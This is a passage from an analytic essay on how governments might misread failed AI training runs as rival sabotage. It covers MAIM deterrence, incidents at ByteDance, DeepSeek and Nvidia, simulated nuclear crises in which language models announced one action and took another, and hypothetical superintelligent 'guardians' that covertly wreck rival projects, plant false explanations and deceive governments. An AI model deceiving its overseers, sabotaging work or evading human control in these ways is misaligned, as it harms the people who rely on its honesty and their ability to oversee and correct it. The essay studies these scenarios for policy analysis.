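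This is a good answer to the objection that unattributed sabotage could not deter anyone. If Ardia believed that any attempt to build a superintelligence would fail, it might not try, whoever the saboteur was. But Hendrycks and Khoja do not say what Ardia would do if it tried anyway and its run collapsed, and misattribution becomes a danger only after such a failure.

Another part of their argument does seem to need attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to show their discomfort with a rival's project by applying increasing pressure to it, and say that if other communication fails, a state can use an early attack to tell the rival that it has crossed a line. Ardia can receive this message only if it knows that an attack happened and who was behind it. If Belmark damages the run but Ardia blames its memory chips and replaces them, Ardia learns nothing about what Belmark will tolerate.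 If the chips really were at fault, Ardia may still blame Belmark and infer a warning that Belmark never gave.

Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, so it is unfair to blame MAIM for them. They argue that agreed steps, continuing talks and inspections would reduce the danger. This is reasonable, and even a government with no theory of deterrence could suspect a rival of sabotaging its most valuable program. But until these measures are in place, governments would expect sabotage without having the means to check for it.

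Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect a project and report only whether it complied with an agreement, without revealing its code. They describe this as speculative. A similar inspector might help Belmark prove its innocence by confirming that it had lost its own training run, although Belmark might prefer to hide the loss.

### Whether every failure would look like sabotage

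Delaney thinks it about 70 per cent likely that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months. If the attacks caused such a delay, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the first two figures gives a 42 per cent chance that China carries out serious attacks, and multiplying all three gives about a 25 per cent chance that it does so and the United States backs down.

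If Ardia started out 42 per cent sure that Belmark was sabotaging its project, and the other figures in the worked example stayed the same, a single unexplained failure would make it 81 per cent sure. That would be enough for Ardia to retaliate, whereas in the original example it took three failures. Ardia would retaliate after one failure if its initial suspicion were anywhere above 28 per cent.

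It would be a mistake to use Delaney's figure in this way, because his 42 per cent covers everything China might do before the United States built a superintelligence, including missile strikes. The chance that covert sabotage caused one particular failure would be much lower. The figures are also one analyst's estimates, and Delaney himself describes escalation risks that might deter China. An Ardian adviser who remembered only that experts considered sabotage likely could easily overlook these limits.

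Even a very suspicious government would not blame a rival for routine failures, such as chips that break down a few hours apart. It would be more likely to suspect an attack if a training run kept collapsing after restarts, or if a model that had been improving suddenly stopped improving. A failure just before an expected breakthrough would also look more suspicious than one in the first week, even though hardware faults can happen at any time.

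Expecting sabotage could also make a government calmer about it. MIRI reports that in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. The sample is small, and players have less to lose than ministers. But the exercises suggest that a government might come to treat sabotage as a routine part of the race, much as it treats espionage. Ardia would then be more likely to suspect Belmark of sabotage but less likely to start a war over it.

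There are theoretical reasons to doubt that such a standoff would stay calm. RAND's model of the race between the United States and China produced mutual sabotage even in its simplest form. Adding repeated rounds, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes or weapons made possible by an AI breakthrough made the model less stable. In the scenario AI Frontiers describes, each side fears being attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, so each has a reason to attack first. A failed training run could start this sequence if Ardia took it for a first attack by Belmark.

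### Three disputes over real AI projects

No state is publicly known to have accused another of ruining the training of a large model. Three recent episodes, all involving China, are similar enough to show where suspicion might fall.

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. Rumours had spread that the sabotage involved more than 8,000 chips and had cost millions of dollars. ByteDance said these claims were greatly exaggerated and that its commercial models were not affected. The next month it sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

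In this case a training project did have a saboteur, but nobody has suggested that he worked for a foreign state. If this had happened in a secret government laboratory, an investigator might have spent weeks looking for a foreign intruder while the culprit worked nearby. But finding an insider would not necessarily clear Belmark. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use "well-placed or blackmailed insiders" for sabotage, so Ardia would still have to find out whether anyone had recruited him.

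On 27 January 2025, when its chatbot was at the top of Apple's American download chart, DeepSeek limited new registrations and blamed a large-scale malicious attack. Chinese state media then reported findings by QAX, a Chinese security firm, that attacks on the company had come from internet addresses in the United States.

A rush of new users can also overload a website, but QAX's findings are evidence that attackers were involved too. The addresses were weak evidence of who the attackers were, like the Gulf internet provider that seemed to point to Iraq in 1998. Still, the episode shows how easily an AI company's trouble can become a story about a rival state. It disrupted a public service but did no known damage to a model, and there is no public record that China retaliated.

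In the third episode, the suspicion came before any failure. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chip company Nvidia to explain possible back doors in its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market. A back door is a hidden means of access that could let an outsider track or disable a chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia said its chips contained no back doors, and the regulator did not publish evidence of any.

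China had another reason to raise the question, since it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, but the American proposals were real. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments use features such as geolocation to keep AI chips away from smugglers and terrorists. A Chinese official could reasonably ask what else an American company might do to a chip it could locate. If a Chinese training run on Nvidia chips then failed without explanation, investigators would already have reason to suspect American sabotage.

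Delaney notes that a rival could exploit such doubts without attacking anything. If it claimed to have planted back doors in another country's models, that country might stop trusting them for military work, even if the claim was false. The rival would then find it hard to deny responsibility if one of those models later failed by accident.

Published American discussions of sabotage could strengthen Chinese suspicions further. *Attacking Big Data*, published by the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, considers whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI. The law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude in the article that carefully designed operations could slow China down without breaking international law, though they say they are not advocating such operations. The article is not evidence of a plan, but an analyst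 in Beijing who was already looking for a culprit might treat it as such.

No government is known to have responded to any of these episodes with force. The ByteDance case went to court, DeepSeek restricted registrations, and Chinese officials reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20. Both the problems and the responses were modest. ByteDance and DeepSeek were also private companies that spoke publicly about what had happened, which a secret state project would probably not do.

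### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

The closest thing to an experiment on how a rival interprets accidents comes from games between AI models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both players announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The actions ranged from surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

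The simulation occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or an officer acting without orders. The player whose action had changed knew it was an accident, but the opponent saw only the action. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games (86 per cent).

The players responsible for these accidents sometimes tried to take advantage of them. One Gemini model reasoned that its accident had probably convinced its opponent that it was more willing to take risks than it was, and decided to use this reputation to secure the territory it had gained. A Claude model thought that an earlier accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. A real government in this position might also see an advantage in leaving a mistake uncorrected. But these comments show only what the players that had the accidents thought their opponents believed,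 which may not be what the opponents actually believed.

GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake. Claude often acted more aggressively than it had announced, apparently on purpose, and GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude could not predict or control its own behaviour. Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 valued consistency and assumed that its opponent did too. The games therefore do not show that models always see hostile intent.

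Accidents did the most harm when a player had already chosen something extreme. In two games with deadlines, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning or an expanded nuclear campaign, and an accident turned its choice into full-scale nuclear war. On Payne's scale, where the maximum of 1,000 is full-scale nuclear war, GPT-5.2's highest level in each game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. But the result fits the worry that Ardia would be more dangerous if it thought Belmark was about to gain a decisive lead.

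These games are less informative about a failed training run. Their accidents were acts of aggression that a player had not intended, so the opponent was right to conclude that it had been attacked. The accidents also happened during crises that were already under way, whereas Ardia's run could fail in peacetime.

The players were language models, not people, and they never made a concession, even when losing. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models behaved much more aggressively than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The games therefore probably exaggerate how aggressively an Ardian cabinet would behave. They would be a better guide if the cabinet relied on such a model for advice, and Payne reports that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring how AI could support their decisions in a crisis.

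## Whether a hidden guardian could keep rivals from blaming each other

Ardia and Belmark already expect sabotage from each other, so a guardian trying to stop their AI projects without causing a war might try to act without either noticing. Several writers have imagined a powerful AI with this kind of job, but they disagree on whether it should hide. They write mostly about human freedom and safety and say little about whom governments would blame for the projects it stopped.

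### Guardians that writers have imagined

The closest match is the Gatekeeper, which the physicist Max Tegmark describes in *Life 3.0* (2017). Its only goal is to prevent the creation of another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. It would begin by spreading ideas that make people value self-determination. If some researchers carried on, it would discourage them, then distract them and, if necessary, sabotage their work. Tegmark thinks the sabotage might go "virtually unnoticed", for example if nanotechnology erased recent progress from the researchers' computers and memories.

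The Gatekeeper therefore acts in secret, but people would probably know it exists, because Tegmark expects them to argue about whether to build it. He does not discuss what a government would think when its project stalled. The Gatekeeper might also have no reason to prevent a war that followed, since Tegmark describes it as indifferent to everything people do except building another superintelligence, and it would not try to stop them from going extinct.

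Tegmark's "protector god" hides more thoroughly. This superintelligence tries to make people happy while letting them feel in control of their lives, and many of them doubt that it exists. It works through small nudges that people mistake for chance, and could use one to avert an accidental nuclear war. But Tegmark does not consider a war that its own secret acts had helped to cause. The protector god also allows some preventable suffering when helping would make its existence too obvious.

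In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes a more limited machine, perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would watch the whole world, prevent technologies that threatened its work, and hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel does not present it as hidden. He thinks either one party would have to install it without asking everybody else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more than they do now.

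Goertzel does consider suspicion, but of the people who build the nanny. Others might think the builders had kept a secret way to control it, and might torture them for the password. One of the nanny's rules is to avoid acts that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. Most people would presumably oppose secret sabotage that was likely to set two great powers against each other, so a nanny that followed this rule would have to consider misplaced blame. Such a nanny may be difficult to build. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* cites Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems of making an AI that reliably shares human values.

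Other writers have debated whether the first group to build a safe and very capable AI should use it to stop all rival projects in one decisive step, called a pivotal act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, gives the example of burning all GPUs, the chips that train AI models. The AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes him in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* as arguing that milder measures, such as improving public debate, would not stop a careless laboratory from destroying the world six months later. In a comment on Critch's post, Yudkowsky says he chose the example to be frank about how frightening such acts are.

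If someone burned every GPU, nobody would think it was an accident, even if whoever did it stayed hidden. In *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022), Critch objects to such plans because they would cause trouble before anyone carried them out. In the discussion of the paper, he argues that the project would frighten other laboratories and institutions while still preparing to act. A commenter replied that causing problems does not settle whether aiming for the act would be worthwhile.

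Critch's objection also applies to a hidden guardian, because somebody has to build it. If Belmark learned that an Ardian laboratory was planning a guardian, it would have good reason to blame Ardia for every later failure. A hidden guardian therefore has to conceal its origin as well as its acts. Tegmark suggests that the protector god might do this by beginning as an AI that some people know about and later erasing their knowledge of it.

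### The case for staying hidden

A government that believes its AI project failed by accident has no one to retaliate against, and unexplained faults are common enough in large training runs that sabotage could pass for an accident. Without crashing a run, the guardian could let Ardia finish a model that was slightly worse than expected, or convince researchers that their whole approach was flawed. A pseudonymous essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum, A. Nobody, imagines a hostile AI that secretly destroys its rivals and corrupts research data so that people blame a basic flaw in AI development. The essay is speculative, and its AI goes on to exterminate humanity, but a guardian could use the same deception to protect people. If scientists in both countries came to believe that AI had reached a natural limit, neither government would have a reason to suspect the other.

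The guardian could also leave years between its interdictions, vary the symptoms and stop both sides' projects, so that neither gained a decisive lead. A superintelligence might foresee a dangerous reaction in time to prevent it. In 1967, news of a solar storm calmed American officers who suspected Soviet jamming. If Ardia's ministers were leaning towards a strike, a guardian might similarly arrange for an engineer to find an explanation in time, and it could reveal itself if that failed.

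Codebreaking in the Second World War shows that people can hide an advantage for years. Tegmark compares his protector god to the British codebreakers in the film *The Imitation Game*, who act on only some of what they learn from German messages so that the Germans will not realise their codes have been broken. In reality, the British also used cover stories. In the Mediterranean, they sent aircraft to "discover" supply convoys whose routes they already knew, so that the enemy would blame the aircraft for the attack that followed. German investigators repeatedly looked into their losses and concluded that their codes were safe. They suspected radar, spies and, in the Mediterranean, their Italian allies, so British secrecy led to suspicion of innocent people.

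### When bad luck forms a pattern

As A. Nobody accepts, researchers might notice a pattern if AI projects kept collapsing at an unusual rate, and might then investigate and improve their security. A guardian would have no reason to stop a harmless project, so it would act when one approached the danger threshold. Stopping every project at the same point would make the pattern easier to notice. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) describes the world under Tegmark's Gatekeeper as full of helper robots with slightly less than human intelligence. People there would surely ask why AI had improved up to that point and then stopped.

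The timing of a failure can be strong evidence of sabotage. Suppose a training run has ten stages, and an accident is equally likely to end it in any of them. A saboteur, whether Belmark or a guardian, would strike only in the last stage, just before the model became dangerous. Sabotage is therefore ten times as likely as an accident to fall in the last stage. In the earlier example, one unexplained failure raised Ardia's suspicion of Belmark from 3 to 16 per cent. If that failure came in the last stage, it would raise suspicion to 65 per cent, and a second such failure would raise it to 99 per cent.

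These figures would be lower if Ardia expected more accidents near the end, perhaps because the last stage puts the most strain on the system. If half of all fatal accidents happened in that stage, suspicion would be 27 per cent after one failure and 82 per cent after two. Ardia might also decide that it had reached a natural limit and suspect nobody.

The guardian could try to hide the pattern by spoiling harmless runs too. But for last-stage failures to be only a tenth of the total, there would have to be nine other failures for every project it needed to stop. Some of these would be accidents, and the guardian would have to cause the rest. This is far more interference than Tegmark's Gatekeeper is supposed to allow, and it would give Ardia many more failures to explain.

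The guardian also could not hold back some of the time, as the codebreakers do in the film. Britain could survive the loss of a convoy, but a guardian that expects a single dangerous superintelligence to destroy humanity cannot allow any project to build one. If projects would otherwise succeed half the time, the chance of ten consecutive failures is about one in a thousand, so investigators who knew about all ten would look for a common cause.

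### Why equal treatment may not clear a rival

Stopping both sides would do little to reassure Ardia if Belmark hid its losses. Ardia would see only its own failed runs and might fear that Belmark was about to gain a decisive lead, even though Belmark had lost its model too.

Spies might tell Ardia about Belmark's loss, but this would reduce Ardia's suspicion only if it could think of one cause for both countries' failures. In the earlier example, three unexplained failures made Ardia 87 per cent sure that Belmark was guilty. If Ardia thinks Belmark's loss was a separate accident, it will consider that loss equally likely whether or not Belmark is a saboteur, and will remain 87 per cent sure. But if both countries bought memory chips from the same factory, Ardia might think Belmark's loss five times as likely if faulty chips had ruined Ardia's runs as if Belmark had sabotaged them. Its suspicion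 would then fall to 57 per cent, below the 70 per cent at which it would retaliate.

The guardian is the true common cause, but Ardia does not know about it. Equal treatment can therefore clear Belmark only if Ardia finds another explanation for the failures in both countries, such as the shared chip supplier.

Applying the same rule to both states can also produce unequal losses. Suppose Ardia attempts a dangerous training run every six months, starting now, and Belmark is 18 months behind. Ardia will have lost three runs before Belmark attempts its first. During that time, it will look as if someone is attacking only Ardia, to Belmark's benefit. To equalise the losses, the guardian would have to sabotage Belmark's projects before they were dangerous. A third state that was too far behind to lose anything might also come under suspicion.

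### Planting a false explanation

The guardian could leave an explanation for investigators to find, such as a defect in a batch of memory chips. If they found it, Ardia would probably stop looking for a saboteur. This may be the most promising way to hide an interdiction that Ardia is bound to notice, because a failure that seems to have an ordinary cause gives nobody a reason to suspect Belmark.

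A guardian that hid its role behind a false explanation could harm innocent people. If it blamed faulty chips, the factory that made them might lose its customers, and the engineer who approved them might lose his job. In a harsher state, he might be accused of treason. The Soviet Union tried engineers for "wrecking" in 1933, and North Korea's leader reportedly responded to failed missile tests in 2016 by looking for traitors. A guardian that cared about people would have to weigh this harm. It could choose an explanation that blamed nobody, such as the cosmic particles that Russian investigators said caused the loss of Phobos-Grunt, but an outside expert found even that explanation unlikely.

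The false explanation might also lead a state to blame a rival. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in its chips. If Chinese investigators traced a failed training run to a defect in American hardware, officials might conclude that the defect was deliberate.

Engineers will also act on what they find. The solar explanation of 1967 held up because it was true. If the guardian gave Ardia a false explanation, Ardia would replace its chips and start again. If the next run collapsed in the same way, the engineers would know that the chips were not the problem, or not the only one. The guardian would then need another false cause, and each one would give investigators another chance to discover the deception. Like the forged record in the Winter Olympics malware, a planted defect could persuade Ardia that it had been deliberately attacked.

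### If the guardian's foresight is only very good

A defender of concealment could answer all these objections by assuming that the guardian would foresee them. A. Nobody makes this argument about patterns, saying that a true superintelligence would predict the risk and make sure that nobody detected its methods. But to assume that a guardian could foresee and prevent every dangerous reaction is to assume that there would be no war. Nor does the assumption favour hiding, since a guardian that never made a mistake could also keep the peace openly.

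A real guardian might be less capable. Goertzel's later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, describes the nanny's intelligence as only mildly superhuman. Suppose it hid and carried out 1,000 interdictions, five a year for 200 years, and that 2 per cent of them would lead a government to attack an innocent rival unless the nanny intervened. If it prevented 99 per cent of those attacks, the chance of at least one would still be 18 per cent. If it prevented 90 per cent, the chance would be 86 per cent. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that each interdiction is independent. A nanny that learned from its mistakes would do better, while one that consistently misjudged a particular government might do worse.

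Preventing an attack would require another secret act, which somebody might notice. Tegmark suggests that a protector god could have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke in the 1930s. If an Ardian minister who favoured war died suddenly during a crisis, his colleagues might think Belmark had poisoned him.

Revealing itself would be the guardian's last resort, and it might come too late. Ardia's leaders would learn in the middle of a crisis that the guardian existed, that it had wrecked their most important program, and perhaps that it had planted false evidence. They might have only hours to decide whether to believe the guardian, and some of them would suspect a trick by Belmark.

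### Unnoticed acts and untraced acts

An interdiction is unnoticed if Ardia sees nothing unusual or accepts an ordinary explanation, and untraced if Ardia suspects an attack but cannot establish who was responsible. The danger comes from untraced interdictions, because Ardia will look for a culprit and does not know that the guardian exists. Leaving no evidence may make matters worse, since Ardia may think only a powerful state could have carried out such a skilful attack.

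Iran put up with centrifuge failures at Natanz that it took for accidents, but when the site was obviously sabotaged in 2021, it blamed Israel and responded within two days. Iran was probably right about Israel. Ardia would be wrong to blame Belmark, but it could be just as confident and respond just as quickly.

The table lists what Ardia might notice if a guardian used various methods, and whom it might suspect. Its entries are inferences from the scenarios and cases above.

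| Method | What Ardia would notice | Likely suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading ideas against superintelligence | Growing public opposition to its project | Nobody, or foreign propagandists |
| Distracting researchers | Resignations and slower progress | Nobody, or rival recruiters |
| Making a finished model slightly worse | Disappointing test results | Its own methods |
| Planting a defect in the chips | A hardware fault | The supplier, or the supplier's government |
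| Ruining every run near the danger threshold | Repeated failures with no known cause | Belmark |
| Burning every GPU | An obvious attack | Belmark, unless it had clearly lost its chips too |

A hidden guardian would have the best chance of keeping the peace if it acted early, before Ardia had invested much in a project. It might make a promising idea fail in a small experiment, or interest a talented researcher in something else. Ardia would not investigate, because it would not know that it had missed a discovery. But the guardian would have to recognise dangerous research years in advance, everywhere in the world. Whenever it missed something, it would later have to stop a large project, and Ardia would probably notice.

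Sabotage that goes unnoticed at first may be discovered later. Fast16 remained hidden for more than 20 years before researchers worked out what it did. Ardia would probably keep its old training logs, and future investigators would have better tools for studying them. If they found one clear case of sabotage, they would re-examine every earlier failure and might discover dozens more. Ardia's leaders would then believe that somebody had been attacking their country for decades. If they still did not know about the guardian, they would probably blame Belmark.

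## Whether an open guardian would avoid the danger

If the guardian stays hidden, Ardia has to explain its lost runs without knowing who caused them. The obvious remedy is for the guardian to reveal itself. The case for this is an inference, since it does not seem to appear in any published work.

If Ardia knew about the guardian, it would suspect the guardian from the start. In the earlier example, three unexplained failures made Ardia 87 per cent sure that Belmark was guilty, because it had not considered a guardian. Suppose Ardia instead starts with a 30 per cent chance that the guardian is stopping its runs, a 3 per cent chance, as before, that Belmark is, and a 67 per cent chance that the failures are accidents. After the same three failures, it would be only 9 per cent sure that Belmark was guilty, and further failures would hardly raise that figure.

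If the guardian claimed responsibility and Ardia believed it, the claim would clear Belmark almost completely. The guardian could also make the claim within minutes, before the ministers had met. If it announced that it had stopped runs in both countries, Ardia would know that Belmark had lost its model too, which Ardia could not learn if the guardian stayed hidden. But the announcement would also reveal that Belmark had come close to building a dangerous model, which might alarm Ardia.

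The guardian could also announce its limits in advance. If it forbade fully automated AI research, the threshold Hendrycks proposes for states, Ardia could predict which of its projects the guardian would stop. A known guardian might also deter states from starting such projects, which would leave fewer failures to explain.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a limit has to be exact. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to find out how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair point about deterrence, but a vague limit is less useful for attribution, because Ardia could not tell whether the guardian had any reason to stop a particular run. But an exact limit would encourage Ardia to work just below it. The guardian could deal with both problems by warning each project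 before acting.

### What could prove a claim

Ardia would want to know whether the claimant really stopped the run, and whether it was an independent guardian or a front for Belmark. Advance notice would help answer the first question. Suppose a training run lasts 100 days and has a 10 per cent chance of a fatal accident, which is equally likely on any day. The chance that an accident ends the run on one particular day is 1 in 1,000. If the guardian names a day in advance and the run collapses on that day, Ardia can practically rule out an accident. But notice would also give Ardia time to disconnect its computers or move the model. Ardia might also mistake the message for an ultimatum from Belmark and strike before that day.

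A sealed prediction would avoid this. A cryptographic hash function turns any message into a short code, and nobody can practically find a second message with the same code. The guardian would publish the code before it acted and the message only after the run had failed. Ardia could check that they matched, which would prove that the message was written before the failure. The message would need to include some random text to stop anyone from guessing it by trying every date. Ardia would also have to check that the guardian had not published thousands of codes and revealed only the message that came true.

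Ardia could also test the claim the way police check a confession, by asking about facts it has kept from the public, such as which of the model's numbers were changed and when. The most convincing answer would be something that Ardia's investigators did not know but could confirm, such as the location of an altered file. This would show that the claimant had been inside the cluster or had learned about it from someone who had, but Belmark's spies might also have been inside.

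A digital signature would show that the same author had written all the guardian's statements. The guardian would keep one key secret and publish a matching one. Only someone with the secret key can produce a signature that fits the published key, so Ardia could recognise a message forged by Belmark or a prankster. The signature would not show who held the secret key. It would be most useful once the guardian had a record, because Ardia would find a signed message easier to believe if earlier ones had correctly described, say, twenty interdictions.

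Ardia might still suspect that the guardian is a front for Belmark, because states have used fronts before. Baliga and colleagues recall that the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee at first appeared to be the work of a lone Romanian hacker called Guccifer 2.0. American authorities later concluded that Russian security agencies were behind it and had used the name to hide their role. Belmark could likewise invent a guardian, give notice of its own sabotage in the guardian's name, supply accurate details and sign every message with one key.

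To rule this out, the guardian would have to do something that Belmark could not, such as stopping a run on computers that Ardia had disconnected from every network and put under guard. But Ardia's worst fear is that Belmark has secretly built a superintelligence, and a superhuman feat would fit that fear well. Ardia would probably be more persuaded if the guardian also stopped Belmark's projects and Ardia could confirm the losses itself. Even then, it might wonder whether Belmark had kept another project elsewhere.

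### Failures the guardian did not cause

A guardian that everyone believed in would also change how states interpreted failures it had not caused. If the guardian never claimed its acts, Belmark could pass off its own sabotage as the guardian's, as the attribution model predicts. In the example above, Ardia's belief in Belmark's guilt would stay at about 9 per cent however often Belmark attacked. The two states would be less likely to fight over an accident, but each would find it safer to sabotage the other.

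Belmark would lose this cover if the guardian claimed responsibility for everything it did. Suppose Ardia trusts the guardian to do so, and thinks Belmark would have a 10 per cent chance of passing off its own sabotage as the guardian's. Suppose also that nobody claims responsibility for accidents. The table shows how sure Ardia would be of Belmark's guilt after three unexplained failures.

| Situation | Belief in Belmark's guilt |
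|---|---|
| Ardia has not considered a guardian | 87% |
| Known guardian that never claims its acts | 9% |
| Known guardian that always claims, and has claimed these failures | 1% |
| Known guardian that always claims, and has not claimed these failures | 90% |

The last figure is above 87 per cent only because Ardia started with a lower chance of accidents. If Ardia retaliates when it is more than 70 per cent sure, three accidents could still lead it to attack an innocent Belmark. An open guardian that claims its own acts therefore prevents Ardia from blaming Belmark for those acts, but not for accidents.

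The guardian could reduce false alarms by explaining accidents as well. It might tell Ardia which chip had failed, and Ardia's engineers could test the chip. Their test would be much better evidence than a bare denial like the one President Trump posted after the Iranian launch-pad explosion in 2019. But if the guardian cleared Belmark whenever it was innocent, Ardia would take any refusal to clear it as an accusation. After real sabotage by Belmark, the guardian would have to choose between lying and exposing Belmark to retaliation. It could avoid this choice only by preventing states from sabotaging each other, which is a much larger job than stopping dangerous AI.

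### Blame for the guardian's builder

People would probably know where an open guardian came from. If a Belmark laboratory had built it, Ardia might see every interdiction as an act by Belmark, and verification would make this worse by proving that Belmark's machine was responsible.

The trouble could start before the guardian existed, as Critch warns it can with pivotal acts. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that an American promise to use a superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, and that even allies would have reason to worry. By this reasoning, Ardia would have a strong motive to attack the laboratory building the guardian, whatever Belmark said about the machine's purpose.

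Officials already identify AI systems by the country that built them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described an American lead in AI as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Knowing that a model was built in China does not establish who used it or whether the Chinese government approved.

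Belmark could answer that it had no control over the guardian. To prove this, it would have to show that its engineers had kept no secret password, which Ardia could not easily check. Losing its own projects to the guardian would be better evidence, especially if the guardian stopped them before anyone else's. Rival governments could also build the guardian together, but governments that trusted each other enough to do this would have less need of one.

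### When states turn on the guardian

Ardia might believe everything the guardian said about itself and still decide to fight it. Axelrod writes that a cyberattack tends to make the victim want revenge because it comes without warning, breaks with precedent and puts the attackers in no personal danger. It also seems treacherous if the attacker is disguised as a non-combatant. An open guardian could give warning and would have no disguise, but its acts would still be unprecedented and would appear to put it in no danger.

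Axelrod also advises states that want to calm a conflict not to attack the other side's core values. He notes that the United States imposed sanctions over the Sony hack partly because the hack threatened free expression. Most countries believe they should govern themselves, and a machine that publicly forbade a government to continue its most important program would offend that belief. A public claim would also reveal a loss that Ardia might have preferred to hide, and Ardia's newspapers might then demand a response.

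A conflict with the guardian might be less deadly than a war between states, and Ardia and Belmark might cooperate against the guardian. But the conflict could also lead to the war that openness was meant to prevent. If the guardian ran on computers in Belmark, Ardia could not bomb them without bombing Belmark. If Belmark was behind in the race and welcomed the guardian's limits, Ardia might treat Belmark as the guardian's ally.

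### Courses between hiding and full openness

The guardian could reveal that it exists without claiming particular acts. This would spare Ardia a public humiliation and keep it from blaming Belmark with much confidence, but it would give real saboteurs the most cover. Ardia would also never know whether a project had failed because it was dangerous, so it could not learn what the guardian would tolerate.

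Private notice seems more promising. The guardian would tell Ardia's leaders what it had done and why, and they could decide whether to tell anyone else. Axelrod cites a US Defense Science Board report that favours a similar approach to retaliation, in which only the adversary's leaders know about the punishment, so they do not come under political pressure to answer it. Syria could ignore the bombing of its reactor in 2007 partly because Israel did not publicly admit to the attack until 2018. Private notice would also leave Ardia free to do nothing.

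Whether an open guardian would avoid the danger depends on who receives its message. If the message went only to an Ardian minister who wanted a war with Belmark, he could hide it from his colleagues. Belmark would not know that the guardian had cleared it of blame, and could not use the message in its own defence. If the guardian sent Belmark a copy, it would also reveal that Ardia had lost its model.

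A guardian that stayed hidden until a crisis would avoid all these difficulties for as long as nobody suspected Belmark. Once a crisis began, it would have little time to convince Ardia's leaders, but sealed predictions would help. Before each interdiction, starting with the first, the guardian could anonymously publish a code made from a message predicting it, without explaining what the code meant. If Ardia prepared to attack Belmark, the guardian could publish the messages, and Ardia could check them against years of dated codes. This evidence would also show that somebody had been deceiving both governments for years, and Ardia might conclude that it was Belmark.

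Of these options, privately notifying each affected government, with limits that everyone knows in advance, seems least likely to cause a war. Governments could still suspect that the guardian is a front, or blame its builder.

### What a hotline can do

States can reduce the danger without a guardian. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link after the Cuban missile crisis, and War on the Rocks reports that they used it dozens of times. In 1983 the American defence secretary called it "invaluable in major crises".

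The telephone link that the United States and China announced between their presidents in 1998 has worked less well. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided in 2001. Calls on a separate link between the two defence ministries require 48 hours' notice. According to Axelrod, China also seems to have twice cut off a hotline for long periods to protest against American actions.

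Different ideas about crises may partly explain this. A China-US Focus commentary criticises the United States for emphasising how to manage a crisis after it has begun, while China wants Washington to avoid provocation in the first place. A government that shares China's view may think that answering the telephone makes it easier for its rival to behave badly.

Even a working hotline cannot prove Belmark's innocence, because Belmark would also deny responsibility if it were guilty. A call about the lost run could still gain time for an investigation, and Belmark could offer evidence that Ardia might check. A hotline would be more useful to a state that had caused an accident. If AI agents escaped from a Belmark laboratory and broke into an Ardian network, Belmark could admit the accident before Ardia decided it was under attack. Researchers at CISS, a Tsinghua University centre, warn that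 mistrustful powers could easily mistake such incidents for deliberate escalation.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The meeting went badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap when the United States proposes limiting a technology.

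Later that year the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, as the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains. Interest revived in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments because it could break into computer systems.

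On 20 September 2026, in New York, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out export controls on chips, which had taken over the Geneva talks. Five days later, during President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for incidents and hold a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. China confirmed this the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical, except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese one uses "AI".

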